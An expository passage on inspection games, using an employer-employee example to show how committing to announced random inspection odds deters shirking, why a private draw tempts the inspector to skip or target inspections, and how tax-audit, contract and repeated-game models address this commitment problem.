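# Random inspection when the inspector can rig the draw: public and third-party lotteries

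## The inspection game and the advantage of announcing the odds first

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party checks whether another keeps to a rule or promise, but cannot check every time. Tax offices audit a fraction of returns, conductors check tickets on some trains, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has far fewer inspector-days than there are days on which a state might cheat. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish these cases from quality control. A factory that samples its own bolts is looking for accidental defects, whereas a tax evader studies what the tax office does and acts accordingly. The purpose also differs, because the inspector mostly wants to deter violations and catches them as a means to that end.

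Random selection makes even a small number of inspections a considerable deterrent. If an employer inspects one day in four and nobody can predict which days, the employee risks inspection every day. The employer can gain still more by announcing the odds beforehand, provided the employee believes them. But an employer that draws lots in private can skip an inspection without anyone noticing, which makes the odds hard to believe. Public lotteries and outside inspectors have been proposed to address this problem. Before considering these proposals, we can use a very small game to measure how much the employer gains from announcing odds that the employee believes.

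### The payoffs

The game has an employer, an employee and a single day's work. The employee either works or shirks. Working costs the employee g in effort and produces output worth v to the employer; shirking does neither. The employer can inspect, at a cost of h, and an inspection reveals with certainty whether the employee worked. The employer pays a wage w unless it has caught the employee shirking, in which case it pays nothing.

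This set-up assumes that the employer cannot make the wage depend on the output, perhaps because the output appears too late or is mixed with that of too many other people. If the employer could look at the output before paying, nobody would need to inspect.

Let v = 100, w = 60, g = 15 and h = 12, in any unit of money. The four possible outcomes are then:

| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
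| **Employer inspects** | Employer: v − w − h = 28; employee: w − g = 45 | Employer: −h = −12; employee: 0 |
| **Employer does not inspect** | Employer: v − w = 40; employee: w − g = 45 | Employer: −w = −60; employee: w = 60 |

The employer gets its highest payoff, 40, when the employee works and there is no inspection. The employee's highest payoff is 60, from shirking without being inspected. Working gives the employee 45 whether or not the employer inspects, so the odds of inspection affect only how attractive shirking is to the employee.

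### When both sides choose at once

Suppose first that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. If the employer is certain to inspect, the employee works, since working yields 45 and shirking yields 0. But if the employee is certain to work, the employer does better not to inspect, which saves 12. If the employer never inspects, the employee shirks and gets 60. If the employee always shirks, the employer prefers to inspect, since losing 12 is better than losing 60, and the reasoning repeats from the start.

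So this game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A pure strategy always takes the same action, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

To find it, let p be the probability that the employer inspects. The employee gets 45 from working. Shirking brings 60 if no inspection takes place and nothing otherwise, which averages 60(1 − p). If either number were larger, the employee would choose that action for certain, and the circle above would start turning again. The two must therefore be equal:

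60(1 − p) = 45, so p = 0.25.

In letters this is w(1 − p) = w − g, which gives p = g/w.

Now let q be the probability that the employee shirks. An inspection always costs the employer h but saves it the wage w only if the employee is shirking, so the employer breaks even on inspecting when qw = h. That gives q = h/w = 12/60 = 0.2. With the payoffs in the table, inspecting then brings the employer 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × (−12) = 20, and not inspecting brings 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−60) = 20.

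At these odds, the employee averages 45 by always working, always shirking or mixing the two, and the employer averages 20 whatever it does. Neither side can do better by switching, but neither has a reason of its own to keep to its particular odds. The employer's 0.25 makes the employee indifferent between working and shirking, and the employee's 0.2 makes the employer indifferent between its own options.

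The inspection rate, g/w, depends on the employee's effort and wage, while the shirking rate, h/w, depends on what an inspection costs the employer. Surprisingly, if the employer halved the cost of an inspection, from 12 to 6, it would still inspect one day in four. The shirking rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, because shirking any more often would make inspection worthwhile for the employer.

Over a hundred average days, the employee works on 80 and the employer inspects on 25, catching 5 of the 20 shirked days. Output comes to 8,000. The employer pays wages on 95 days, which costs 5,700, and spends 300 on inspections. That leaves a profit of 2,000, or 20 a day. If the employee always worked and the employer never inspected, the profit would be 40 a day, or 4,000 in total. Inspections account for only 300 of the 2,000 lost.

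### When the employee sees the odds first

With one rule changed, the employer chooses p first, tells the employee, and cannot depart from it afterwards. The employee then decides whether to work, knowing the odds but not the result of the random draw that decides whether an inspection takes place.

To do this, the employer needs commitment, which is the power to bind itself now to an action that it may later prefer not to take. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls the version in which the inspector commits to its odds first and the other side sees them inspector leadership. Economists call the general idea a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. To make the odds credible, von Stengel supposes a "roulette wheel" or another device that determines with a verifiable probability whether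 the inspector inspects.

The employee's problem is now simple. Shirking is worth 60(1 − p), working is worth 45, and p is a known number.

| Announced odds | Employee's payoff from shirking | What the employee does | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | shirks | −60 |
| 0.20 | 48 | shirks | −50.4 |
| 0.25 | 45 | works | 37 |
| 0.30 | 42 | works | 36.4 |
| 1 | 0 | works | 28 |

If the announced probability of inspection is below 0.25, the employee always shirks. Raising it toward 0.25 helps the employer a little, by catching more shirking and saving more wages, but the employer still loses about 48 a day just below the threshold. At 0.25 the employee works, and the employer's average payoff jumps to 0.25 × 28 + 0.75 × 40 = 37. Each further percentage point of inspection costs 0.12 and achieves nothing, because the employee is already working, so the best probability to announce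 is 0.25.

The employer inspects as often as it did when both sides chose at once and still spends 3 a day on inspections, but it now earns 37 instead of 20. The whole gain comes from the employee working every day instead of four days in five.

The algebra shows what the 17 consists of. With announced odds, the employer gets the output, pays the wage and bears the average cost of inspection:

v − w − (g/w)h = 100 − 60 − 3 = 37.

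In the simultaneous game its payoff is the same whether or not it inspects, so the simpler case of not inspecting gives the figure. It gets output with probability 1 − h/w and always pays the wage:

(1 − h/w)v − w = 80 − 60 = 20.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives vh/w − gh/w = (v − g)h/w, which here is 85 × 12/60 = 17. The first factor, v − g = 85, is the net loss from a shirked day (output lost minus effort saved). The second, h/w = 0.2, is how often the employee shirks when the employer has not committed to the inspection odds in advance.

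The employee gets 45 a day in both versions. Over a hundred days of the simultaneous game, the employee saves 20 days of effort by shirking, worth 300, and loses five days' wages, also worth 300. The employee therefore loses nothing on average by giving up shirking, and the employer gets the entire benefit. Their combined payoff rises from 65 to 82 a day.

How much an employer gains from announcing the odds depends heavily on the cost of inspecting. At h = 6 the advantage falls to 8.5, and it nearly disappears when inspection is almost free. If an inspection costs 70, more than the wage it could save, an employer without commitment would never inspect. The employee would know this and always shirk, so the employer would lose 60 a day or, more sensibly, not hire. With announced odds of 0.25, the employer still makes 100 − 60 − 17.5 = 22.5, so promising inspections can be worthwhile even when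 each one costs more than it could recover. This time the employee is worse off, dropping from 60 to 45.

Under leadership, the inspections also no longer catch any violations. The employer inspects on 25 days in a hundred, and the employee is at work on all of them. Von Stengel uses this in his own model, where the result does not depend on how bad a caught violation would be for the inspector, because nobody is ever caught. Likewise, changing the employer's −12 in the table to −50 would not change the best announcement or the payoff of 37.

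### The tie at exactly 0.25

At odds of exactly 0.25, the employee gets 45 from either working or shirking, so these payoffs give the employee no reason to prefer working. The argument so far has assumed that the employee works, which gives the employer 37. If the employee shirked, the employer would get −48. If the employee shirked a fifth of the time, as in the simultaneous game, the employer would average 20, the same as in that game.

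The employer can easily avoid this problem by announcing slightly higher odds. At odds of 0.26, the employee would get 44.4 from shirking and strictly prefers to work, and the employer gets 36.88. At 0.251, the employer gets 36.988. Michael Maschler, who introduced the leadership version of the game in the 1960s, assumed that an indifferent inspectee picks the action that suits the inspector. He noted that an inspector who doubted this could get as close as he liked to the same payoff by raising the odds a little.

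Von Stengel gives a tighter argument, which he credits to Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir, that Maschler's assumption is not really an extra assumption. It relies on subgame perfection, a stricter idea of equilibrium in which the employee's plan must be a best response to every announcement the employer could make, including those it never makes. Suppose the employee plans to shirk with some positive probability q when the odds are exactly 0.25. The employer then gets 37 − 85q at 0.25 and would do better with slightly higher odds. But any odds above 0.25 can be improved by moving closer to 0.25 (0.251 is better than 0.26, for example), so the employer has no best announcement and the two plans cannot form an equilibrium. A best announcement exists only if the employee works at the tie, so equilibrium requires this regardless of the employee's goodwill.

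A real employer would add a margin anyway, since it can only guess at the employee's cost of effort. If g were 16 instead of 15, the threshold would be 16/60, or about 0.267, and an employee told that the probability was 0.25 would always shirk. Setting the probability five percentage points too high costs the employer 0.6 a day, while setting it one point too low costs about 85.

### Where the game comes from

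The game began in arms control. Melvin Dresher set it out in a 1962 memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, while he was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events and has to decide how to spread the inspections out. The items might be weapons coming off an assembly line under a treaty that limits production, and the events might be seismic tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. Dresher worried that the inspected state, rather than the inspector, might tamper with the population being sampled to make detection less likely. Others have used different characters, such as the customs inspector and smuggler in *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis.

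Dresher's game was zero-sum, so whatever one side gained the other lost. Announcing a mixed strategy brings no advantage in such a game, because the most a player can guarantee against an opponent who knows the odds is also what that player gets when both choose at once. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption, which fits inspection poorly. Catching a violation is bad for the violator, but it also means that the inspection regime has failed to deter, so both sides would have preferred compliance. Likewise, the employer and employee are both worse off on a day when the employer catches the employee shirking than on a day of work. When both sides want to avoid some of the same outcomes, an announcement can steer them away from those outcomes.

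Maschler also explained why the inspector can announce the odds first: the other player has already promised to do a duty and cannot very well declare an intention to break that promise. This is true in most workplaces and under most treaties. If an employee could openly commit to shirking one day in five, the employer would be just willing not to inspect, and the employee would average 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48 instead of 45.

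*Inspection games*, a chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir in a handbook of game theory, surveys the game's later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, as well as its use in disarmament. The employer and employee example, with its notation v, w, g and h, comes from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's textbook *Game Theory* (1991), where it is an exercise in mixed strategies.

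Von Stengel gives the fullest modern treatment of leadership. He returns to Dresher's setting, in which there are fewer inspections than periods, and lets the inspectee attempt several violations, each with its own reward. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens, and so knows how many remain. Von Stengel calls the game recursive because what remains after each period is a smaller game of the same form, and he solves it by working up from the shortest games. Each period can then be written as a two-by-two table much like the employer's.

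In a small example with two periods, the inspector has one inspection and the inspectee intends one violation. If the violation succeeds, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1; if it is caught, the inspectee loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. Von Stengel's formulas give a one-in-three chance of inspection in the first period, whether or not the inspector announces and commits to the odds first. If the two sides choose at the same time, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector commits first, the inspectee complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used the inspection. That happens one time in three, so the inspector's expected loss is 1/3. The inspectee's expected gain is 1/3 either way. As in the employer's game, commitment helps the inspector without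 changing the odds or hurting the inspectee.

In von Stengel's general result, the inspector likewise commits to the odds of the simultaneous game, and the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain, then violates as often as possible once they run out. The right odds depend only on the periods and inspections left, not on how many violations have gone undetected. This matters in practice because an inspector does not know what happened in the periods without an inspection and could hardly follow odds that depended on it.

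All of this requires an inspector that can commit to the odds it announces. Von Stengel notes that an inspector that cannot commit would not inspect at all if the inspectee were sure to act legally.

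## Why the employer is tempted to change the draw

Each day under announced odds, the employer announces that it will inspect with probability 0.25, the employee works or shirks, and the employer makes the draw and then inspects or does not. The employer's payoff of 37 depends on it always obeying the draw. If the employer draws lots in its own office, it can ignore the result and nobody else will know.

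### What the employer saves by skipping

Suppose the employee believed the announcement and worked, and the draw now calls for an inspection. The day's work is over, so an inspection cannot make the employee do any more of it, and there is no shirking to find, so it cannot save the wage. Inspecting only costs the employer 12, leaving it with 28 instead of 40. The draw calls for an inspection on a quarter of days, so an employer that always skips it saves 3 a day on average and earns 40 instead of 37.

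The employer can earn that 40 only while the employee believes the announcement, and an employee who thinks through the four steps has no reason to believe it. An employer that expects work will not inspect, whatever odds it has announced, so the employee may as well shirk and collect 60. But an employer that expects shirking will inspect, which gives the employee a reason to work, and the reasoning repeats just as it did without an announcement. The announcement therefore has no effect on either side. Neither knows the other's choice when making its own, so even if hours pass between the two decisions, the game is the same as if both chose at once. In its only equilibrium, the employee shirks one day in five and the employer averages 20.

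So the freedom to save 3 a day leaves the employer 17 a day worse off. Intending to carry out every inspection is not enough, because the employer still averages 20 if the employee doubts this and shirks one day in five.

Counting inspections would not reveal the unravelling either, because the employer inspects on 25 days in a hundred in both versions of the game.

An employer can also turn up for the inspection and barely look. In *Timing of Verification Procedures*, an economic study of when an employer should check on its staff, Strausz (2005) gives this as one reason a promise to check may not be binding, because the value of a check can depend on effort that nobody else observes.

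### Inspecting on suspicion

So far the employer has had no information about the particular day, but real employers pick up hints, such as a late delivery or a customer complaint. Let s be the probability that the employer privately assigns to shirking when it decides. The average saving in wages, 60s, exceeds the cost of 12 whenever s is above h/w = 0.2, which is also the shirking rate in the simultaneous game.

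At a suspicion of 0.05, the employer loses 9 on average by inspecting, so it would prefer to skip the inspection. At a suspicion of 0.4, it gains 12 by inspecting, so it would prefer to inspect even if the draw selects no inspection. The employer may therefore want to inspect too much as well as too little.

If every employee had the payoffs in the table and believed the announcement, they would all work and the employer would have nobody to suspect. But employees differ, and one whose effort costs 20 instead of 15 gets 40 from working and 45 from shirking when the chance of inspection is 0.25, and so shirks every day. An employer that can guess who these employees are will want to inspect them more often than the draw selects them.

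Targeting means choosing whom to inspect by preference or suspicion while claiming that the choice was random. The preference may have nothing to do with shirking. A manager might spare a friend or pester someone who complained about him, and use the supposedly random draw as an excuse.

Targeting can do harm even when the number of inspections is right. Suppose an employer has 100 employees with the payoffs in the table. It tells them that it picks 25 at random each day, but takes all 25 from the 50 it trusts least. Each distrusted employee is inspected with probability 0.5, twice what it takes to make them work, and the trusted ones are never inspected. Once the trusted employees notice, they shirk and get 60 instead of 45. The employer makes 50 × 40 − 25 × 12 = 1,700 from the distrusted half and loses 50 × 60 = 3,000 on the other. It loses 13 per employee overall, whereas an honest draw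 would have earned it 37. The employer would presumably notice the missing output and start to suspect the trusted half, and each side would again have to guess what the other will do.

An inspector who openly chooses whom to inspect by suspicion is not targeting in this sense. *Optimal Tax Enforcement* (McCubbin, 2004), a review for the US Treasury, explains that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, openly ranks tax returns by a score that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax bill. The IRS keeps the formula secret, but it does not pretend that these audits are random.

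### Why a private draw is hard to check

An employee who suspects the employer of skipping inspections has very little evidence. Even if the employer honestly inspects with the announced probability of 0.25, three days in four will have no inspection on average. A day with or without an inspection is therefore consistent with the announcement, and the employee never sees the draw.

Only a long record can be strong evidence that the employer rigged the draw. If the employer never inspects, the chance that an honest draw would have given the same record is 0.75 after one round and 0.75² = 0.56 after two. It first falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold for rejecting a claim, after eleven rounds, when it is 0.75¹¹ = 0.042.

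Even this is weaker evidence than it looks if the employee picks out the eleven rounds afterwards. A dry spell of at least eleven rounds requires an inspection (probability 0.25) followed by eleven rounds without one (0.042), so the chance that such a spell starts at any given round is about 0.0106. Over 440 rounds, an honest employer will produce four or five of these spells on average.

A careful employer would keep inspecting, but could announce odds of 0.25 and quietly use 0.20. That is a serious breach, because an employee who knew the true odds would get 48 from shirking and only 45 from working. To detect it, an observer has to count inspections for long enough to tell the difference from chance variation.

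Over n rounds, the number of inspections averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The observer picks a number of inspections low enough to raise the alarm. If the observer accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest employer, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the honest average of 0.25n. If the observer also wants an 80% chance of catching the dishonest employer, the same level has to be 0.842 standard deviations above the dishonest average of 0.20n. The gap between the averages, 0.05n, must cover both distances:

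0.05n = 1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × n) + 0.842 × √(0.20 × 0.80 × n).

Dividing by √n gives 0.05√n = 0.712 + 0.337 = 1.049. So √n is about 21, and n is about 440.

Over 440 rounds the honest employer averages 110 inspections and the dishonest one 88, and the observer raises the alarm if there are 95 or fewer. This takes about 21 months with one round per working day, or eight and a half years with one a week. Even then, the dishonest employer has a one in five chance of going undetected. Larger deviations are much easier to detect. If the true probability of inspection were 0.10, about 40 rounds would be enough. At 0.225, which is still too low to make the employee work, the observer would need about 1,800.

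These calculations apply to skipped inspections. The employer with 100 employees carried out all 25 inspections a day, so counting the total would not reveal its targeting. An observer would have to count inspections of trusted and distrusted employees separately, and would first need to know whom the employer trusts.

By contrast, a single exception disproves a promise to inspect everyone in a group. McCubbin points out that if the IRS pledged to audit everyone in some group and did not, at least some members would know.

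### Tax authorities that cannot commit

Tax economists have studied this problem in detail. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, began with a tax authority that can commit to an audit rule in advance. They compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the authority audits everyone who reports an income below some level and nobody who reports more. They found that the cutoff rule does at least as well if taxpayers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. McCubbin notes that random audits can raise more revenue if taxpayers dislike risk.

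Suppose the cutoff is 50,000. Someone who earns 30,000 reports the truth, because an audit is certain, while someone who earns 90,000 reports 50,000 and is not audited. All the audits therefore fall on honest people and find nothing, just as the employer's inspections do under leadership. Their purpose is to stop the person who earns 90,000 from reporting 30,000. Once the returns are in, that purpose has been served, and the authority could save the entire cost of the audits by cancelling them. But the scheme fails if taxpayers expect the authority to do so.

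An inspector's management targets can make the temptation worse. One stated aim of the IRS was to reduce the number of audits that lead to no change in the tax due. McCubbin considers this aim misguided if audits deter evasion, because successful deterrence produces such audits. A manager who has to meet the target has a reason to skip audits that seem likely to lead to no change.

Reinganum and Wilde came to regard commitment as an unrealistic assumption. According to McCubbin, they argued that individual taxpayers cannot verify whether the IRS has followed its announced strategy, and that there is no "higher power" to make a government keep its promise. In *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984), they therefore studied a game in which the taxpayer files a return first and the authority then decides how much effort to put into checking it.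 The taxpayer knows his income, but the authority knows only how likely different incomes are.

In the equilibrium they describe, the authority puts less effort into checking higher reported incomes, and people with higher true incomes under-report by less. This reverses the pattern under the cutoff rule, where people with the highest incomes hide the most. McCubbin explains that if the amount hidden rose with income, the authority would want to audit high earners more once it had seen the returns, so the low audit rate that made hiding attractive would not last. The result concerns equilibria in which people with different incomes file different reports, and the game has others. McCubbin also notes that an authority without commitment collects less revenue on average than one that can commit to the best strategy.

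*A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) simplifies the problem to two levels of income. Only a person with high income has a reason to lie, and only a report of low income is worth auditing. The authority audits if the chance that such a report is false exceeds the cost of an audit divided by the sum of the unpaid tax and the fine. This is the employer's rule of inspecting when suspicion exceeds h/w, with that sum in place of the wage.

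They then limited the authority's budget so that it could audit only a fraction of taxpayers. Each person who cheats now makes the authority less likely to audit the next cheater. If the limit prevents audits that the authority would like to carry out, everyone with a high income generally cheats. The authority is willing to carry out its threat but lacks the staff, so it must be able to afford the audits it announces, as well as intend to carry them out.

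Wilde described a companion version of the model in Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a magazine article from 1986. This version has no budget limit and includes people who always tell the truth. If more of the others become willing to lie, the authority becomes readier to audit, and each potential liar lies less often. In this model, the increase in potential liars and the drop in how often each one lies cancel exactly, so neither lies nor audits increase. The number of lies settles where the authority is just willing to audit, much as the employee's shirking settles at one day in five.

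An individual employee of the inspecting organisation often decides whether to inspect, and that employee has their own incentives. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, consider a tax authority that wants its auditors to follow a cutoff rule. If it pays them for the evasion they uncover, they will audit firms above the cutoff, where the evasion is, and if it pays them nothing for their audits, they will not audit at all. So the temptations to target inspections and to skip them both reappear inside the organisation, even if its leaders sincerely want to keep their word.

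Di Porto and colleagues also estimated what a lack of commitment costs in practice, using audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. The data were consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheats as possible. In a simulation, replacing this approach with a centrally enforced cutoff rule raised revenue by only about 5%, partly because the agency was already collecting more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. The employer's loss of 17 out of 37 is far larger and should not be taken as typical. The Italian estimate is also limited because the agency did not audit firms at random, so the figures for evasion among unaudited firms depend on the model's assumptions about how auditors and firms behave.

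### Writing the inspection into a contract

Strausz doubts that an employer could solve the problem by writing the odds of inspection into the employment contract, since neither the employee nor a court could easily verify that the employer had randomised as required. He observes that many real contracts allow for checks without specifying how often they will happen. The contract therefore has to give the employer its own reasons to inspect.

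*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) derives the best contract of this kind for a buyer who hires a producer without knowing the producer's costs. *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015) describes the set-up as one where costs are either low or high and the buyer offers a contract for each case. A low-cost producer sometimes claims to have high costs, and the buyer audits some of the high-cost claims. Without false claims the buyer would have no reason to audit, just as the employer would have no reason to inspect if the employee never shirked.

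Khalil found that the buyer audits more often than it would if it could commit. It also asks a high-cost producer to make more than it would if it knew the costs, and the producer earns nothing extra from its private knowledge. But Pollrich argues that a contract with random audits of Khalil's kind is never optimal if a mediator can take the producer's report in confidence and advise the buyer whether to audit.

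Strausz studied a case closer to the employer's. An agent works or shirks, a check always reveals shirking, both sides are risk-neutral, and no court can verify the output. If the employer must decide whether to check before learning anything about the result, Strausz's formulas give the same equilibrium as the employer's game. At a wage of 60, the employer inspects on one day in four and the worker shirks on one day in five.

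He also lets the employer choose the wage. A lower wage saves money, but the employer then recovers less by catching a shirker, so the employee can shirk more before inspection is worth its cost. With v = 100, g = 15 and h = 12, the best wage is √(12 × 100), or about 34.6. The employee then shirks on 35% of days, the employer inspects on 43%, and the employer averages 30.7 a day. If the employer could commit, it could pay a wage of 15, inspect every day and make 73. Freedom to set the wage therefore raises the value of commitment from 17 a day to about 42. The employer here inspects less often without commitment, whereas Khalil's buyer audits more often, so a high inspection rate does not show that an employer can commit.

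Strausz's main result concerns an employer that sees how the work turned out before deciding whether to check. In his model, an employee who works always succeeds, and one who shirks sometimes succeeds by luck. A failure therefore proves that the employee shirked, and the employer will inspect to save the wage. If shirkers succeed half the time, they lose the wage the other half, which at a wage of 60 is more than enough to make working the better choice. Nobody shirks, so no work fails, and the commitment problem disappears without the employer ever having to pay for an inspection.

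However, Strausz notes that if honest work could also fail, even rarely, no equilibrium would exist in which the employee always works. The solution also breaks down if shirked work usually succeeds. Suppose it succeeds four times in five, with the average loss from a shirked day still at 100. Inspecting only failures would catch a shirker 20% of the time, but deterring shirking at a wage of 60 requires 25%. The employer must therefore inspect some successes too, but a success makes it less suspicious. The employee has to shirk on about 24% of days, instead of 20%, before the employer puts the probability of shirking after a success at 0.2. The employer is about 1.5 a day worse off than if it had decided whether to inspect before seeing the result.

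If the employer could commit to ignoring extra information, having it would never hurt, but without commitment the employer may do better to avoid it. In Strausz's example, watching a live camera feed can be better than keeping the recordings and deciding later whether to review them.

The employer could also make the wage depend on whether an inspection took place, which a court can verify more easily than the odds. According to Pollrich, *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization* (Strausz 2001) shows that this eases the commitment problem. Pollrich adds that the problem vanishes if audits are perfectly accurate. For example, the employer could pay 48 instead of 60 to an employee it inspects and finds working. The lower wage would offset the 12 that the inspection costs. The employee would work at any odds above 15/48, or about 0.31, and the employer would make 40 a day.

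But this contract charges employees for inspections that clear them, and it encourages the employer to inspect too much. Because inspections are free to the employer, even a slight suspicion makes it worthwhile to inspect every day, which leaves the employee with 33 and spends 12 a day without adding any deterrence. McCubbin reports that in several models of tax auditing with commitment, the best policy does the opposite and rewards people whom an audit finds honest. Such a reward would give an employer that draws lots in private more reason to skip inspections, since a bonus of 5 for an employee found at work would raise the saving from each skipped inspection from 12 to 17.

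## The case for trusting the employer's reputation and published inspection counts

An employer that hires people for years has more to lose from skipping an inspection than the 12 it saves, because later employees will shirk if they learn that it has stopped inspecting. It may therefore need neither a public lottery nor an outsider to keep it honest.

### Inspecting every day

Suppose a new employee arrives each day, knows on which earlier days the employer inspected, and cares only about that day's pay and effort. The employer also cares about later days, but it values a payoff of 1 tomorrow at only δ today, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

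The simplest way for the employer to build a reputation is to drop the draw and inspect every day. Employees work as long as the record is unbroken. If the employer misses a day, employees stop trusting it, and both sides permanently return to the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which gives the employer 20 a day.

Keeping the record intact earns 28 a day. Missing today's inspection earns 40 today and 20 a day from then on, so the employer gains 12 once and loses 8 on every later day. Those later losses are worth 8δ/(1 − δ) today, and the employer keeps inspecting if

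8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12, so δ ≥ 0.6.

Most employers would easily meet this condition. An employer that discounts the future by 10% a year has a daily discount factor above 0.999. Even one with a 40% chance of closing down after each day would just meet it.

Reputation therefore raises the employer's payoff from 20 to 28 without outside help. The payoff is still 9 short of 37 because the employer also inspects on the three days in four when an honest draw would not have required it.

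If the employer can also choose the wage, even this gap disappears. When Strausz's employer could commit, it did best by paying 15 and inspecting every day, which earned 73. That plan has no randomness, so anyone can see whether the employer follows it. Missing an inspection would save 12 once and reduce later earnings to 30.7 a day, so a discount factor of about 0.22 is enough to keep the employer inspecting. The private draw becomes a problem when the wage has to stay well above the cost of effort, perhaps because of a minimum wage or competition for staff, or when the employer cannot inspect everyone.

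### Why a private draw cannot earn more than 28

If employees see the inspections but not the draw, even an employer with a good reputation cannot earn 37 by going back to the draw and inspecting one day in four. This follows from a general result that Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin proved in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (1990).

Let V be the highest average payoff the employer can get in any equilibrium of the repeated game, where today has a weight of 1 − δ and everything afterwards has a weight of δ. An equilibrium worth V cannot begin with a day when the employee is certain to shirk, because the employer would get at most −12 that day. The employee must therefore work with some probability, which requires a chance of inspection of at least 0.25. So the employer must be willing to inspect.

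An employer willing to mix gets the same from both actions, so its payoff from the whole game is the payoff it gets when it inspects today. That is at most 28 today, followed by at most V:

V ≤ (1 − δ) × 28 + δV, so V ≤ 28.

The discount factor cancels, so patience does not help. The employer earns 12 more on days without an inspection. If later employees treated it equally well in both cases, it would never inspect. They must therefore treat it worse after a day without an inspection, even if it obeyed the draw, by just enough to offset the 12.

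Suppose employees do this by returning for a while to the equilibrium worth 20. The employer earns 37 a day in good spells and 20 in bad ones, and a patient employer averages 28 only if good spells make up 8 days in 17. An employer that has never disobeyed the draw would therefore be distrusted more than half the time. It could earn the same 28, with no shirking, by inspecting every day.

Fudenberg and colleagues also identify when the bound does not apply. If others can examine the randomising device afterwards, which is the idea behind a public draw, a patient employer can earn 37. The bound also does not apply to an employer that does not discount and cares only about its average payoff over an endless future, since no finite run of bad days affects that average. It does apply if the employer discounts the future even slightly.

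The other exception offers more hope for reputation. So far, everyone has assumed the employer is purely self-interested. Suppose instead that employees think there is a small probability that the employer always draws honestly, with, say, a 0.26 chance of inspection. A self-interested employer can then imitate the honest kind. According to results by Fudenberg and Levine, summarised by Fudenberg and colleagues, its average payoff can rise towards what it would earn by committing to that chance of inspection, here 36.88, as the discount factor approaches one.

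An employer may earn trust by publishing its inspection counts over many rounds. But it takes about 440 rounds to distinguish an inspection probability of 0.25 from one of 0.20 with reasonable confidence, so the employer may have to care about payoffs hundreds of rounds away. Employees also have to believe from the start that the employer could be honest, which is hardest where trust is already low.

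### When the same people keep meeting

An employee who stays in the job can be rewarded or punished later, which makes far more outcomes possible. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for this case. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force on them. In their model, a player must pay to observe what another did, and nobody sees who has paid. The players can make public announcements after each period.

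Their method works roughly as follows in a month of 20 working days. The employer secretly picks one day at random to inspect, and the employee secretly picks one day at random to shirk, as a test of the employer. At the end of the month, they announce their days at the same time, and the employer also announces what it saw.

If the employer skipped the inspection and claims to have found the employee working on the 7th, there is a one in 20 chance that the employee shirked that day, in which case their announcements contradict each other. An employee who takes a second day off runs a similar risk that the employer was watching. Nobody can tell which of them broke the rules, so both are punished when their announcements conflict. If the players are patient, the punishment can be severe enough that even a small chance of it deters them.

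With the numbers from the employer's game and the wage paid every day, the employer would earn 95 − 60 − 0.6 = 34.4 a day this way. If one inspection could cover 100 days instead of 20, it would earn 38.9. The more patient the two sides are, the fewer inspections they need, and the employer's payoff can approach 40, more than the employer would get by announcing odds to a new employee each day.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman illustrate their theorem with two business partners who each get 1 if both work and 0 if both shirk. A partner who shirks alone gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Earlier work showed that if the partners see only their joint output, which depends partly on luck, their average payoffs cannot add up to more than 1. If each can check on the other and both are patient enough, each can average close to 1, however much a check costs.

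This does not contradict the bound of 28, because the two results make different assumptions:

| | Bound of 28 | Folk theorem |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | a new one each round | the same one throughout |
| **Inspections** | everyone sees them | hidden until the announcements |
| **Other evidence** | none | announcements and planned test days |
| **Patience** | any discounting | discount factor close to one |

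The employer must hide each inspection, because an employee who saw the month's only one on the 3rd could shirk until the end of the month. The fixed number of inspections matters too. Ben-Porath and Kahneman explain that if the employer held a new draw each day, it would need compensation for every inspection. After a long enough run of inspections, it would be due more compensation than the rest of the game could provide.

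The test days would be an unusual term in a job description, and they prevent full compliance. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) observe in *Relational Enforcement* that the employer in such a scheme needs some violations as a reason to inspect, although violations become rarer as the players become more patient.

Patience also has to be large compared with the cost of a check. *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring* (Lehrer and Solan, 2018) studies two players who interact so often that even a cheap check costs far more than a single round is worth. The players can then typically sustain a narrower range of payoffs than the folk theorem would allow. So an employer cannot get the benefits of patience just by dividing the same work into shorter rounds.

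### Publishing the number of inspections

An employer with a large workforce has a simpler option. Suppose it has 100 employees and promises to inspect exactly 25 each day, chosen at random. It pays an inspection firm 300 in advance, with no refunds, and publishes the number of inspections carried out.

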